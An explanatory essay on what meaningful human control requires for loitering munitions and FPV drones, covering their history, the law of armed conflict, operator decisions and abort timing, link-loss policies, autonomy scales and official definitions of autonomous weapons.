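# Human control of loitering munitions: what "meaningful" control requires of small guided weapons

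## Loitering munitions and the basic rules of attack

A loitering munition is an expendable, uncrewed aircraft with a built-in explosive charge. It flies to an area, circles until it or a person finds a target, then dives onto the target and explodes. Newspapers often call it a "suicide drone" or "kamikaze drone". The smallest models fit in a backpack and the largest are about four metres long. Most send live video to an operator, a soldier on the ground who picks the target on a screen. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) traces the use of these weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. For more than a decade, governments have argued over how much of the decision to strike must stay with a person. Critics of automation ask for what is usually called "meaningful human control", which means that people should keep enough knowledge of, influence over and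 responsibility for each use of force, but there is no agreement on how much is enough.

The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions In Focus* (2017) defines these weapons by the time they spend in the air before the strike, which lets the operator decide when to strike and what to hit. Some writers build autonomy into the definition instead. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* describes them as autonomous missiles and borrows a definition from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, under which the weapon searches, decides and attacks with no chance for a person to step in. That definition fits the earliest models well but is a poor fit for the American Switchblade, which a soldier steers by video and which the same article counts as a loitering munition. The Center's broader definition is more useful here because it leaves open how much the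 weapon does on its own.

### Missiles, drones and racing quadcopters

A guided missile usually gets its target before launch. A loitering munition gets an area. That is how SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, separates the two, and the same survey has an awkward case for its own line. The crew of a British aircraft can give the Brimstone missile an area and a type of target, armoured vehicles, and the missile then searches for a match by itself. What remains of the difference is mostly time. Brookings compares two weapons built to destroy the same thing, air-defence radars: the HARM missile has about four and a half minutes between launch and explosion, while the Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for two and a half hours. (Its manufacturer now advertises nine.)

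NATO's definition of a missile doesn't distinguish loitering munitions from other missiles. Missile Matters' *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones?* points out that the definition covers any self-propelled munition with a controlled course, including the long-range Shahed-136 "drone". Loitering munitions fit it as well. The basic Shahed shares their "kamikaze" nickname, but it doesn't loiter and flies to a point that someone fixed beforehand.

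A reusable armed drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, fires missiles and comes home, whereas a loitering munition is itself the projectile. The distinction is less clear for loitering munitions that can return. SIPRI found that some larger types could fly back to base if they met no suitable target, although most destroyed themselves. *L-297 Loitering Munitions* (Breiner and Ferran, 2024), written for NATO's munitions safety centre, lists retrieval and reuse among the features that make the weapons hard to fit into existing safety programmes.

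The first-person-view (FPV) drone is now the most numerous of these weapons. Its basic form is a small racing-type quadcopter with an explosive attached, which the pilot flies by hand into the target while watching through its camera, often with goggles. In the simplest case, another drone finds the target and the FPV pilot flies straight there without loitering. But a pilot can also send an FPV drone out to search first, and then it differs from a purpose-built loitering munition largely in workmanship and price. The name hardly matters for questions of human control, because in both cases a person watching a small video image decides whether to destroy what it shows.

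### From radar hunting to mass production

The first loitering munitions were developed to attack the radars that guide ground-based anti-aircraft missiles. Those missiles had become very dangerous to aircraft, and a radar crew under attack can make a missile homing on its signal lose track by switching the radar off. Israel had dealt successfully with such defences in Lebanon in 1982, using decoys and radar-homing missiles, and SIPRI traces the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, to that experience. The user assigns the Harpy an area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. It circles the area and attacks without human approval when it detects a matching signal. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy can break off and resume circling.

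Germany, Britain and the United States began work on loitering weapons that could attack on their own, but none of the programmes SIPRI lists got past development. This was partly because of cost and technical problems, and partly because of unease about letting a machine do the targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times. Objections to handing over the targeting decision therefore date from the weapon's early development, and some came from its intended users.

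The Harop, which the same Israeli company showed publicly in 2009, brought back a human operator. It carries a video camera and a two-way link, so the operator can look at a target, order the attack and call it off. SIPRI says it also has a fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for radars. Azerbaijan used the Harop against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, including a bus full of volunteers. An operator reportedly approved the strikes.

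The American campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan created demand for smaller loitering munitions that infantry could carry, and the Switchblade 300 is the best-known result. It weighs about 2.5 kg and has a range of about 10 km, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023. The Harpy weighs 114 kg, according to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023). A soldier launches the Switchblade from a tube, and it stays in the air for about 15 minutes. The manufacturer says that the operator must approve each strike and can call it off if, say, a civilian walks into view.

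Purpose-built loitering munitions are not always cheap. Bode and Watts put the cost of a Switchblade 300 nearer $50,000 than the $6,000 sometimes reported, and the US Army's 2026 budget lists the larger Switchblade 600 at $170,000 each. The FPV drones used in the war in Ukraine are far cheaper. *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) describes one such attack. They are also made in large numbers. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports a figure the president gave in July for drones of every kind, along with a target of 20 million. In November 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* estimated the year's production of FPV drones alone at about 8 to 9 million. If both figures are roughly right, most of the drones Ukraine makes are small aircraft of the type that pilots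 fly into their targets.

### The critical functions and the loop

Much of what a loitering munition does automatically is uncontroversial. The Switchblade's operator, for instance, points to what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer handles the flying. The debate about control centres on three tasks, known as the critical functions: identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it. Identifying means recognising that a shape on the screen is, for example, a tank. Selecting means deciding to attack that tank rather than the one behind it. Engaging means carrying out the attack.

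A Switchblade's operator identifies and selects the target, possibly with help from recognition software, and orders the attack. The weapon can then hold its aim on the target. With a Harpy, a person decides in advance to attack any radar of a certain kind in a certain area, and the weapon finds and strikes one on its own. Nobody has looked at that particular radar or at who is standing beside it. Definitions differ on whether this makes the Harpy an "autonomous weapon".

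People in this field describe human control of a weapon in terms of a loop. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot strike until that person approves, *on the loop* if it will strike unless that person stops it, and *out of the loop* if that person can neither approve nor stop a strike once the weapon is active. SIPRI gives the example of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun. The maker first designed it to carry out the whole attack sequence alone, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the company added modes. In the first, an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives the command to fire. In the second, an operator watches and can override the gun. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time. According to the company, every customer at the time had chosen the first mode.

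The line between "in the loop" and "on the loop" is less clear for loitering munitions. SIPRI classifies as "in the loop" a mode in which the weapon looks for preset types of target while an operator supervises and can abort until a few seconds before impact. Strictly, that operator is on the loop. Manufacturers' brochures use "in the loop" at least as loosely. The phrase also describes only a person's chances to intervene, so a soldier who approves a strike after two seconds with a blurred picture is as fully in the loop as one who has watched the building all morning.

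### Why small size matters

That second soldier probably isn't flying a small munition. A 2.5 kg aircraft has to lift its motor, battery and explosive, which leaves little weight for cameras and computing. The picture is likely to be coarser than a Reaper crew's, and any onboard recognition software has less image detail and computing power to work with.

A short flight has both an advantage and a drawback, though discussion tends to cover only one of them. Bode and Watts quote an argument from Article 36, a British campaign group, that a weapon becomes less predictable the longer it operates and the wider the area it covers. On that measure, fifteen minutes over one village is far better than nine hours over a province, since what the soldier knew at launch is probably still true at impact. But fifteen minutes, including the time spent reaching the area, is little time to work out whether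 the men in a courtyard are soldiers. Most of these weapons also cannot return, so an operator who finds no suitable target loses the munition anyway. That may be some reason to settle for a doubtful target as the battery runs down.

*Loitering Munitions in Modern Combat* (Williams 2025), by a US Army Special Forces captain writing under a pseudonym, recommends the weapons because they let squads and platoons make precision strikes without help from higher command. That help includes legal advice, which the law of war obliges states to make available to commanders. Legal advisers mostly work at headquarters, however, and a platoon in a trench will not consult one during a 15-minute flight. The operator's knowledge of the law has to come from training and from orders issued beforehand.

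A backpack munition allows less human control than a Reaper, which has a crew, long surveillance and a chain of approvals, but more than the mortars and grenades that infantry mostly use it to replace. A mortar crew typically cannot see where its bomb lands or call it back, whereas a soldier using a loitering munition has a camera and an abort command. This advantage in control seems real for a single weapon under a single attentive operator.

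Because these weapons are cheap, armies can use them in numbers that make it harder to keep to that case. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) reports that Ukrainian service members logged 1.8 million results of completed missions in one module of the army's digital command system in September 2026, or about 60,000 a day. They may not all have been strikes, but no staff could review even a modest fraction of them one by one. Some makers also want one operator to run many munitions. The Turkish company STM says its Kargu-2 can fly in a group of up to 20.

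### Four rules for any attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies the same rules to loitering munitions as to rifles and bombers. The main written source of these rules is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey, which all make loitering munitions, have not joined it, but the core of the four rules below still binds them as customary law.

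An attacker may destroy an object only if it is a military objective, meaning that it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and that destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, brings a definite military advantage. A road bridge can be a military objective while enemy ammunition lorries cross it every night. A month later, when the front has moved on and only farmers use the bridge, it may no longer be one, though it looks the same from the air.

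The rule of **distinction** requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. Civilians lose this protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected. For example, an operator may see a man walking along a field at dusk with something long over his shoulder. If it is a hoe, the operator may not attack him. If doubt remains about whether he is a civilian, the operator must presume that he is.

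**Proportionality.** This rule forbids an attack on even a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. An army lorry parked beside a crowded market is a military objective, but destroying one lorry would not justify killing a dozen shoppers. An hour later, on an empty road, attacking the same lorry could be lawful. There is no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and reasonable commanders will sometimes disagree.

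**Precautions in attack.** Those who plan or carry out an attack must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to check the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Suppose an operator is diving a munition at a parked military car when a cyclist comes round the corner. If destroying the car doesn't justify killing the cyclist and there is still time to abort, the operator must break off the attack. Many loitering munitions can then circle and try again once the road is clear.

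## What the operator decides between launch and impact

Whether an operator can break off an attack in time to spare a passing cyclist depends mostly on when the cyclist appears. Suppose a reconnaissance drone crew tells a platoon that an enemy ammunition truck is using a farm track a few kilometres away. The platoon has one small loitering munition that can fly for about 15 minutes, a soldier who operates it from a tablet, and a commander who must approve the strike.

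### One mission, step by step

At launch, the operator knows what the drone crew reported and how old the report is, where friendly troops are, and which places are off limits. Nobody has yet seen the truck through the munition's camera. The commander decides only to send this weapon to this area. The operator can still look elsewhere, choose another target or attack nothing, though the munition will probably be lost even if it doesn't attack.

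During the search, the tablet shows live video and the munition's position, height and speed. The Warmate, made by the Polish company WB Group, can follow a route the operator has set, circle over an area or fly wherever its camera points, according to company material that Bode and Watts summarise. So the operator's main decision is where to look, and it is still reversible. While the camera is over the farm track, nobody checks the lane behind the barn, and the operator will later have to judge the danger to civilians from whatever the camera happened to pass over.

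The operator usually recognizes a target gradually, seeing first a vehicle, then a truck, then perhaps an army truck, and may never be sure that it is the one in the report. The video doesn't show what is under the truck's tarpaulin. Sometimes software finds the object first. On the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, a radio sensor can detect a radar and direct the camera to it, and Watts and Bode report that the operator then has a chance to inspect the target before approving an attack. The operator is then checking a target that a machine has proposed, and people tend to check such proposals too lightly, a tendency called automation bias.

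Choosing the target may take one movement of a finger. Bode and Watts quote an official at Elbit Systems, an Israeli manufacturer, who described the process as "really just dragging and dropping an icon on the screen". Approving the strike is a separate judgement, even when one person does both within a second. After the operator chooses one truck over another, for example, the commander must decide whether destroying it at that moment is lawful and worth a munition. They can delay that decision for as long as the battery lasts.

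The munition then dives. As the truck grows on the screen, its surroundings move out of view, and the operator only has to decide whether anything has changed enough to call off the attack.

The operator aborts an attack by ordering the munition to turn away. TWZ's *Secretive Army Suicide Drone Smashed Mock Air Defenses During Advanced War Games* describes controls that let an operator shift the weapon off its target late in the dive if bystanders appear. A munition that is too low to climb away will still hit something, so an operator who aborts very late is in effect choosing a second place to hit. In a test of another munition, the Hero 400EC, a helicopter crew took control after it was launched from elsewhere. TWZ reports that an operator on board several times locked the munition on to floating hulks and metal containers, began the final attack and aborted before impact. The abort command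 evidently worked, but the operator presumably knew before each dive that an abort was coming, so the test provides little evidence of how people react to a surprise.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, calls decisions taken before a problem arises *prior control* and decisions taken as it arises *real-time control*. Prior control gives the operator time to think, but the situation may change before the weapon strikes. Real-time control uses current information but may leave no time to think. The paper recommends settling as much as possible in advance while keeping the ability to make late corrections. A weapon that can select targets by itself makes the operator rely more on prior control, and how much more depends on exactly what the operator chose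 before the software took over.

### Five arrangements

Most weapons in this debate fit one of five arrangements. The arrangements classify missions rather than models of munition, because many munitions can work in more than one way.

| Arrangement | What a person chooses | What the software settles |
|---|---|---|
| Steered to impact | The target, and the aim all the way down | How to keep the aircraft steady |
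| Marked target | One object | Which object in the picture is still the marked one |
| Designated group | One group, such as a convoy | Which member of the group to hit |
| Category with consent | A kind of target, then each single strike | Which objects to propose |
| Category and area | A kind of target, a place and a period | Which object to hit, and when |

A munition is *steered to impact* if a person aims it by video until it hits, as the pilot of a basic FPV drone does. If the pilot looks away, the drone has no record of the target. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets American policy on autonomous weapons, does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand.

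With a *marked target*, the operator marks an object on the screen and orders the attack, and the munition then follows that object by itself. Early versions of the Switchblade 600 combined this with steering. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators largely piloted them and gave up control only for the final dive, and the munition could keep pursuing the selected target without a link. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish machines that make a decision from machines that carry one out, such as a guided torpedo, whose target people have chosen by the time it leaves the ship. A munition diving at a marked truck seems much the same, as long as the software keeps tracking the right truck. If the truck drives under some trees and two trucks come out, the software has to determine which one the operator marked.

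An operator can also choose a *designated group*, such as one convoy on one road, and let the software select which vehicle to hit. The American directive accepts this for a "specific target group", which it defines as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank doesn't qualify. But a group can scatter before the weapon arrives. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation detected by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. According to the article, such a search would arguably break the link with the original human judgement. A group can also gain members. If an ambulance joins a convoy after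 the operator has designated it, the weapon might hit the ambulance even though nobody has made any decision about it.

Under *category with consent*, a person names a kind of target, such as armoured vehicles, and the software searches for matches, but the operator must approve each strike. If the operator is busy, distracted or cut off and does not respond, the munition does not strike. The American company Anduril markets its Altius munitions as having an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final decision on every target, which means the operator is in the loop.

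A *category and area* mission needs no further consent. Someone chooses a kind of target, a place and a period, and the munition strikes what it finds there. The Harpy attacks radars this way. Its user also has to decide in advance what happens if the search fails. Watts and Bode note that a newer version, the Harpy NG, can then attack a preset secondary target or ditch in a preset area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a much looser case, in which ten drones came down on a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets and that the users expected everything in the selected area to die. On that account, the choice of target category hardly limited what the drones could strike within the area. A weapon that strikes unless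 a supervisor stops it also belongs under this heading, because it doesn't need the supervisor's consent, although an attentive supervisor can still prevent a good deal of harm.

The table runs from the most human activity to the least. Toward the bottom, less activity roughly means less control, but the relationship is less clear at the top. Steering takes up most of a person's attention, and a pilot struggling to hold a diving drone on a moving truck may not notice a child at the roadside. An operator who has marked the truck is free to watch the road. Marking also has clear advantages if the pilot's hand is unsteady or the picture breaks up. An army that moves from steering to marking may therefore improve control, provided that operators do watch the road and can still abort.

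### The last four seconds

In this example, the marked target is the truck on the farm track. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual weapon. The munition flies at 40 metres per second. The video reaches the operator 0.3 seconds late, the operator needs 2 seconds to react, the abort command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, and the munition needs 1.5 seconds to turn away.

0.3 + 2 + 0.2 + 1.5 = 4 seconds

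4 seconds × 40 metres per second = 160 metres

The operator cannot respond in time to anything that happens in the last 4 seconds, while the munition covers the final 160 metres. If a cyclist comes round the corner 5 seconds before impact, the operator can save the cyclist with a second to spare. If the cyclist appears 3 seconds before impact, the operator will probably see the cyclist and may well send the abort command, but the munition will still hit the truck.

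No operator can control a weapon right up to impact, because sending a command and turning the weapon both take time, though live video can continue until then. Israel Aerospace Industries advertises control over the Mini Harpy "up to the last moment", in a passage that Watts and Bode quote, but a buyer would do better to ask how long before impact an abort still works.

Half of the 4 seconds is the operator's reaction time, and 2 seconds is an optimistic estimate. It may be enough for someone who is watching the right part of the screen and has already decided what would justify an abort, but it is very little for someone who must first work out whether the figure by the truck is a soldier, and then whether the truck is worth that person's life. If this takes 5 seconds instead of 2, the final stretch in which it is too late to react grows to 7 seconds, or 280 metres. Prior control can shorten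 it. If a commander says before launch, "if anyone on a bicycle or on foot comes near, break off", the operator only has to notice the person, not weigh the decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that when a system is designed to leave a decision to someone without enough time or awareness, that person becomes a scapegoat for the design.

The delays also affect aim when a person steers to impact. By the time each picture arrives, the munition in the example has moved 12 metres, and it moves another 8 before the pilot's correction reaches it.

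As the munition closes in, the camera shows the truck more clearly but less of the area around it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the picture covers a strip of ground 100 metres wide from 400 metres away. At the same zoom, it covers 40 metres from 160 metres away, or 20 metres on either side of the truck. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second can be just outside that frame at the last moment when an abort would work, and reach the truck at the same time as the munition, so an operator could do everything right and still have no chance to avoid hitting the cyclist.

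The abort command by itself protects only people whom the operator has already seen, or who come into view early enough for the operator to abort. A wider view would help, as would a second drone watching the road from above, with someone assigned to monitor its video. Checking the approaches to the target before the dive would also help, but it uses up flight time.

### When the link fails

Radio links to small aircraft fail often enough that someone has to decide beforehand what the munition should do if it loses its link. There are three basic policies. The munition can *break off*, either turning away to wait for the link to return or going to a place chosen in advance. It can *disarm*, so that its warhead does not detonate as designed when it comes down. Or it can *continue* the attack.

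If the link in the truck example drops 8 seconds before impact and the munition is set to continue without it, an abort command must leave the operator at least 8.2 seconds before impact to arrive in time. The operator must see the problem at least 2 seconds before sending the command, in a picture that is 0.3 seconds old.

8 + 0.2 + 2 + 0.3 = 10.5 seconds

10.5 seconds × 40 metres per second = 420 metres

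So nothing that happens in the last 10.5 seconds, or 420 metres, can change the outcome. The sum no longer includes the turn because the munition would have had ample time to turn if a command had reached it. In that time the cyclist covers more than 50 metres, and a car at town speed covers about 150.

Breaking off removes this danger in the example, because the munition abandons the attack when it loses the link, while there is still time to turn, but it also misses the truck. An enemy could prevent every strike by interfering with the radio, and hills or buildings would prevent some. Disarming should also spare the cyclist from the explosion, but it leaves a damaged munition with explosive in it by a farm track, where the farmer may find it.

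If the radio link fails and the munition continues its attack, the role of the human decision depends on the arrangement. With a marked target, the munition carries out a decision that someone made seconds earlier about a particular truck. With a designated group, the human decision is older and less exact. Under category with consent, the munition strikes without the consent, so the mission becomes a category and area mission. This change seems the hardest to defend, since the operator may have agreed to launch only because each strike would need approval. A munition that was being steered to impact has little means of continuing unless it also has software that can take over and follow the target.

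The US Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. In 2012, it also required that such a weapon, if carried on an uncrewed aircraft, not select and engage new targets when communications weakened or failed, though it could finish an attack on a target already selected. The 2023 directive no longer contains this rule. The omission matters less than it might seem, because a weapon meant to find new targets after losing its link would still count as autonomous, and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials both before development and before use. But the old rule was easier to test than a definition based on intent, because engineers knew what the weapon had to do when communications failed, and a tester could cut the link to check.

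The current directive's more general rule requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of the commander and the operator, or else end the attack or get further input from the operator. Without a link, the operator can't give further input, so a munition that has exceeded its time or left its area must stop. One that is 8 seconds from a marked truck is still within both limits, so it may continue. The text may soon change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, and Just Security gives the deadline as 90 days.

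An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that US forces preparing for a war in the Indo-Pacific without dependable communications increasingly need autonomous weapons, and that the human judgement that matters is the one that authorises force before anyone deploys the weapon. A rule that every attack must stop when the radio link drops would make many munitions useless where armies most want them. But the time between that judgement and the attack can vary greatly. A person who marked a truck 8 seconds before the link dropped knew what was around it at the time, while a person who sent a munition to search an area for armoured vehicles 40 minutes earlier knew only what was likely to be there. The argument is fairly strong in the first case, but in the second it holds only where civilians are very unlikely to turn up.

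A commander could also choose a policy between the two, allowing the munition to continue if the link drops within the last 3 seconds and requiring it to break off if the link drops earlier. With the numbers above, nothing in the last 5.5 seconds could then change the outcome, instead of the last 10.5. The limit would depend on the target and the place, and might reasonably be zero beside a market.

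All of these policies depend on the operator being able to tell when the link has gone. A frozen picture of an empty road looks much like a live one. The American directive requires weapon controls to give "transparent feedback on system status" and to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. For a diving munition, that could be as simple as an obvious warning that the picture has frozen.

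### One operator, many munitions

WB Group claims that one operator can "effectively control" up to ten Warmates at once in a coordinated attack. Bode and Watts, who quote the claim, warn that controlling so many could quickly overload the operator, especially when time is short. They add that automation can make the operator's job harder even as it reduces the manual work, because the operator has to understand what each munition is likely to do and the limits of its software.

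The truck example gives a feel for the problem. Suppose the operator now has ten munitions diving at ten trucks and looks at each picture in turn for 2 seconds. A cyclist who appears just after the operator's eyes have moved on stays unnoticed for another 18 seconds. The 4 seconds in which nothing can help become as many as 22, and the 160 metres become 880. Nobody has changed the weapon, the radio or the approval rule, and on paper a person still supervises every strike and can abort any of them. (Real operators would not look round so mechanically, and an alert from the software might catch the cyclist first. But then the operator depends on the software to notice bicycles.)

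The number of munitions also affects which arrangements are possible. One operator can't steer ten munitions to impact but can mark ten targets one after another, though by the tenth the first mark may be several minutes old. With category and consent, the proposed targets form a queue. If each takes 20 seconds to check and ten arrive in one minute, the operator has 200 seconds of work to do in 60, and must either let targets go or check faster. A designer can easily avoid this by letting the munitions strike unless the operator objects, but the mission then becomes category and area, even though nobody set out to abandon consent. Van Diggelen and colleagues list three reasons why armies want autonomy: large numbers of machines, poor connections, and a pace too fast for remote control.

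In their own small trial, the researchers put eight soldiers through a virtual-reality rescue mission in which each team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Some participants said that control over the robots mattered to them but should not add to their workload, for example by requiring them to approve many of the robots' actions. Participants also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. These are a few people's opinions about unarmed robots, but the two complaints conflict, because keeping track of a robot that is out of sight is itself work. The researchers responded by looking for ways to limit communication and decide more in advance, which is sensible for a search robot but brings back the problem of old information for a weapon.

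When several munitions attack together, each strike can also change the scene around the remaining targets. After the first one hits the leading truck in a convoy, smoke may hide the rest, drivers may run or surrender, and people from a nearby house may come to help the wounded. If the operator approved the attack on the fifth truck a minute earlier, none of those people were on the road at the time. Someone has to look again before that truck is hit, and the attack has to be planned to allow time for it.

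The simplest remedy is to let only one munition dive at a time while the others circle. If each attack needs 30 seconds of the operator's full attention, ten attacks take five minutes, which fits within a 15-minute flight if the search has been short. The operator can then give each target about as much care as a single-munition crew would. But the trucks at the back have five minutes to leave, and an army that bought ten munitions to strike ten trucks at once will dislike the delay.

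## Levels of autonomy and the line between guided and autonomous weapons

The five arrangements sort missions by what a person chooses. Engineers began rating automation on scales long before anyone negotiated about autonomous weapons. Governments now want a simpler scheme, with a single line between guided and autonomous weapons. The law of war covers both kinds of weapon, but most of the new rules under discussion would apply only to autonomous ones, so an army or a manufacturer may benefit greatly if its munition is classed as guided.

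### Scales of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines. It has ten levels. In the version that most later writers use, the computer:

1. gives no help, so the person does everything;
2. offers a full set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
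4. suggests one;
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts;
7. acts, then always informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only if asked;
9. acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it;
10. acts and ignores the person.

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. If the operator is distracted or loses the link, a level 5 weapon does not attack, but a level 6 weapon does. The two levels could look almost identical on a tablet, with a box around a truck and a button beside it. Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the computer reports afterwards. That matters for an underwater robot that will keep working all day, but much less for a munition, which has exploded by then.

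Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, reduced the scale to five levels of human supervision in *Staying in the Loop* (2016). At level 1, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At level 2, software offers several targets and a person chooses among them. At level 3, software picks the target, but a person must approve the attack. At level 4, the person has only a limited time to veto the attack, and at level 5 no person takes part.

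Sharkey accepts level 1, and also level 2 if the person has the time and information to deliberate, but rejects level 3 on the grounds that automation bias makes approval too easy. This is stricter than the official definitions discussed below, which generally treat a weapon that waits for approval as non-autonomous. The distinction between choosing and agreeing seems sound, though it can be small in practice. If software lists three vehicles and two of them are burnt-out wrecks, the operator at level 2 is in effect only approving the third.

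A single autonomy score poorly describes a munition that navigates alone but strikes only on command. Suppose it scores 9 on Sheridan's scale for flying and 1 for choosing and attacking a target. A second munition scores 1 and 9 because a pilot flies it to a village by hand, and its software then chooses a target and attacks. Both average 5 and have a top score of 9, but only the first leaves the decision to kill to a person.

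Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. When an operator marks a truck and the munition steers itself into it, automation is low for the decision and high for the action. The other two ratings depend on who points the camera and whether software helps to recognise the truck. Four ratings describe the weapon much better than a single one, but they don't cover how long ago the operator made the decision, how large an area the weapon may search or how many other munitions the same operator is watching.

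Some specialists want to drop levels of autonomy. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended this in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), arguing that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and the person work together. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue that autonomy has more than one dimension, since a machine may manage well without help and still have little freedom to choose what it does. They add that automating a task changes the work left to the person rather than simply reducing it.

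An operator who marks a target for a loitering munition instead of steering the weapon into it may gain control by handing over a task. In that case, a scale on which higher numbers mean less control would be wrong to rank marking above steering. Levels are still useful within one function, such as approving a strike, where levels 5 and 6 differ meaningfully.

### Three definitions

Official definitions mostly ignore flying and ask a yes-or-no question about the critical functions. Under the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, a weapon is autonomous if, once someone activates it, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also lets the operator step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. It still counts as autonomous, so an abort button does not move a weapon across the line. (The directive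 spares some supervised weapons from senior review, chiefly those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attack. A munition hunting trucks would not benefit.)

The software of a *semi-autonomous* weapon may find and track possible targets, rank them by priority, time the shot and guide the dive, provided that an operator selects the target or the specific target group.

The directive also counts many "fire-and-forget" missiles, which need no guidance from their crew after launch, as semi-autonomous. Some of these find their target only after launch, so the crew's procedures must make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the sensor's view when it switches on. This is feasible for a missile flying for one minute towards a tank that somebody has just seen, but hardly for a munition that searches for 40 minutes, unless the area is almost empty. The directive sets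 no limit on search time, but this condition has much the same effect for weapons that rely on the clause.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, defined autonomous weapons in its 2021 position as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it triggers its own strike when its sensors pick up something that fits a general target profile. The user therefore doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time or place of the strike. A landmine fits this description, and the ICRC accepts that mines can count as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

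The newest definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 covers weapons and other technology "operating together", if the combination can identify a target, select it and engage it without an operator stepping in, and if this "results in loss of life". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes and criticises the paragraph.

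This definition requires three functions, while the American and Red Cross definitions require two. Norway told the group that it had made a big concession by accepting identification as a further requirement, according to the automatic, unofficial transcript of the 31 August morning session published by the United Nations (2026). The extra requirement could matter if an operator identifies five vehicles as enemy trucks and leaves the munition to choose which one to hit. The software then selects and engages the target but arguably doesn't identify it.

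The words about loss of life seem to exclude a weapon that only destroys equipment. Panama asked whether a weapon would drop out of the definition if a civilian it attacked lost a limb but survived. Norway objected that nobody could classify a weapon by its results until after it had fired. The group responded by pairing the opening of the paragraph with subparagraph (b), which keeps a system in the category even if a particular use only damages objects or causes injury. The Harpy therefore seems to qualify, because although it targets radars, an explosion that destroys a radar can kill the crew.

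"Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", which the United States and Israel had found unclear. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the meaning was the same. EJIL: Talk! doubts this. Under the older wording, a component belonged to the weapon system only if it had a meaningful functional link to the weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the system, since the battery can fire without it. The new wording can cover looser networks, in which one device finds a target, another checks it and a third attacks, and the devices may change from one attack to the next.

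A cheap drone that only flies to the object it is given may be part of an autonomous weapon system if a reconnaissance drone and a separate program supply that object and no person steps in. The same drone is an ordinary guided weapon when a soldier supplies the object, so nobody could tell which it is by inspecting it.

### Targets that a person has chosen

Under GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, a weapon remains autonomous even when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, for example by programming it to attack armoured vehicles. Otherwise no weapon would count as autonomous, because a person always specifies what such a weapon looks for.

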